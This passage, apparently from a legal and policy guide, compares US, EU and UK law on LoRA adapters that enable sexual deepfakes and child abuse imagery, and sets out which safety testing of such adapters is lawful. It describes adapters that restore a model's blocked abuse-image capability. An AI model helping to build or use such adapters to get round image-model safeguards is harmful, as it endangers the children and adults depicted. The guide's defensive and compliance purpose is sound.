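A LoRA isn't an image, so the person it depicts can't use this procedure to have it removed. If the uploader added a sexual sample picture, the person depicted can ask the host to take it down, but the adapter could stay online. The Act doesn't punish someone for making an adapter or for generating a picture that they never publish or threaten to publish. Other federal laws cover child sexual abuse material, and state laws may go further on images of adults.

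| Law | Maker of an adapter | Host | User | The image itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban, from 2 December 2026 | Unclear for an adapter alone; yes if they offer a complete system within the ban | Probably not for storage alone; possibly if it offers the running app | Yes, if acting professionally and with that purpose | Left to national law |
| UK offence on child abuse image generators, not in force on 25 August 2026 | Yes | Protected until it knows, then must act promptly | Yes, for possessing the tool | Already illegal under older laws |
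| UK offence on creating intimate images, from 6 February 2026 | Not for the adapter alone | Not for storage alone | Yes, for creating or requesting an image | Yes |
| US Take It Down Act, with removal duties from 19 May 2026 | No | Must remove images after a valid request | Yes, for publishing or threatening to publish | Yes |

A host that serves all three places can't base its policy on American law alone. The simplest approach is to treat an adapter as seriously as the images it is designed to make, and to use the same complaint form for both.

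### What testing is lawful

Developers can't simply generate images to test whether a LoRA restores a model's ability to produce child sexual abuse material. Good intentions are not a general defence to making such images, and once the UK offence is in force, possessing the adapter could also be a crime.

The UK offence has narrow defences for preventing, detecting or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for Ofcom when it carries out its duties as the online safety regulator. Under a technology testing defence in the same Act, the Secretary of State, a government minister, can permit relevant organizations to possess these generators for purposes such as finding out what a model can do. A company can't grant itself this permission, and it shouldn't begin testing on the assumption that it would qualify.

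The EU's ban allows legitimate testing of whether a system complies, but only where national law already provides a defence. A company with offices in several countries would have to check each country's law. In the United States, attempting to generate such images is unlawful whatever the purpose.

For most developers and hosts, benign proxies are therefore the only practical way to test this category. Proxy tests also let other researchers repeat the work and examine the pictures. No single proxy fully matches the real material, so it is sensible to use several, each matching a different part of the problem, and to ask an authorized organization to run any test that needs the real material.

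Developers have more freedom to test sexual images of adults. To avoid making an intimate image of someone who hasn't agreed, a developer could use a generated picture of a person, as AI Forensics did, or work with consenting adults who know how the company will use and store the results. The company should still check local law on pornography and restrict access to the test images.

Tests on live users also need a plan for illegal uploads. The Spaces that AI Forensics set up never produced an image, but at least one visitor uploaded a picture of a girl with a request to undress her. Any service that accepts photographs can receive illegal ones, so before it opens, its operators should decide what to record, who may see those records and which authority to notify.
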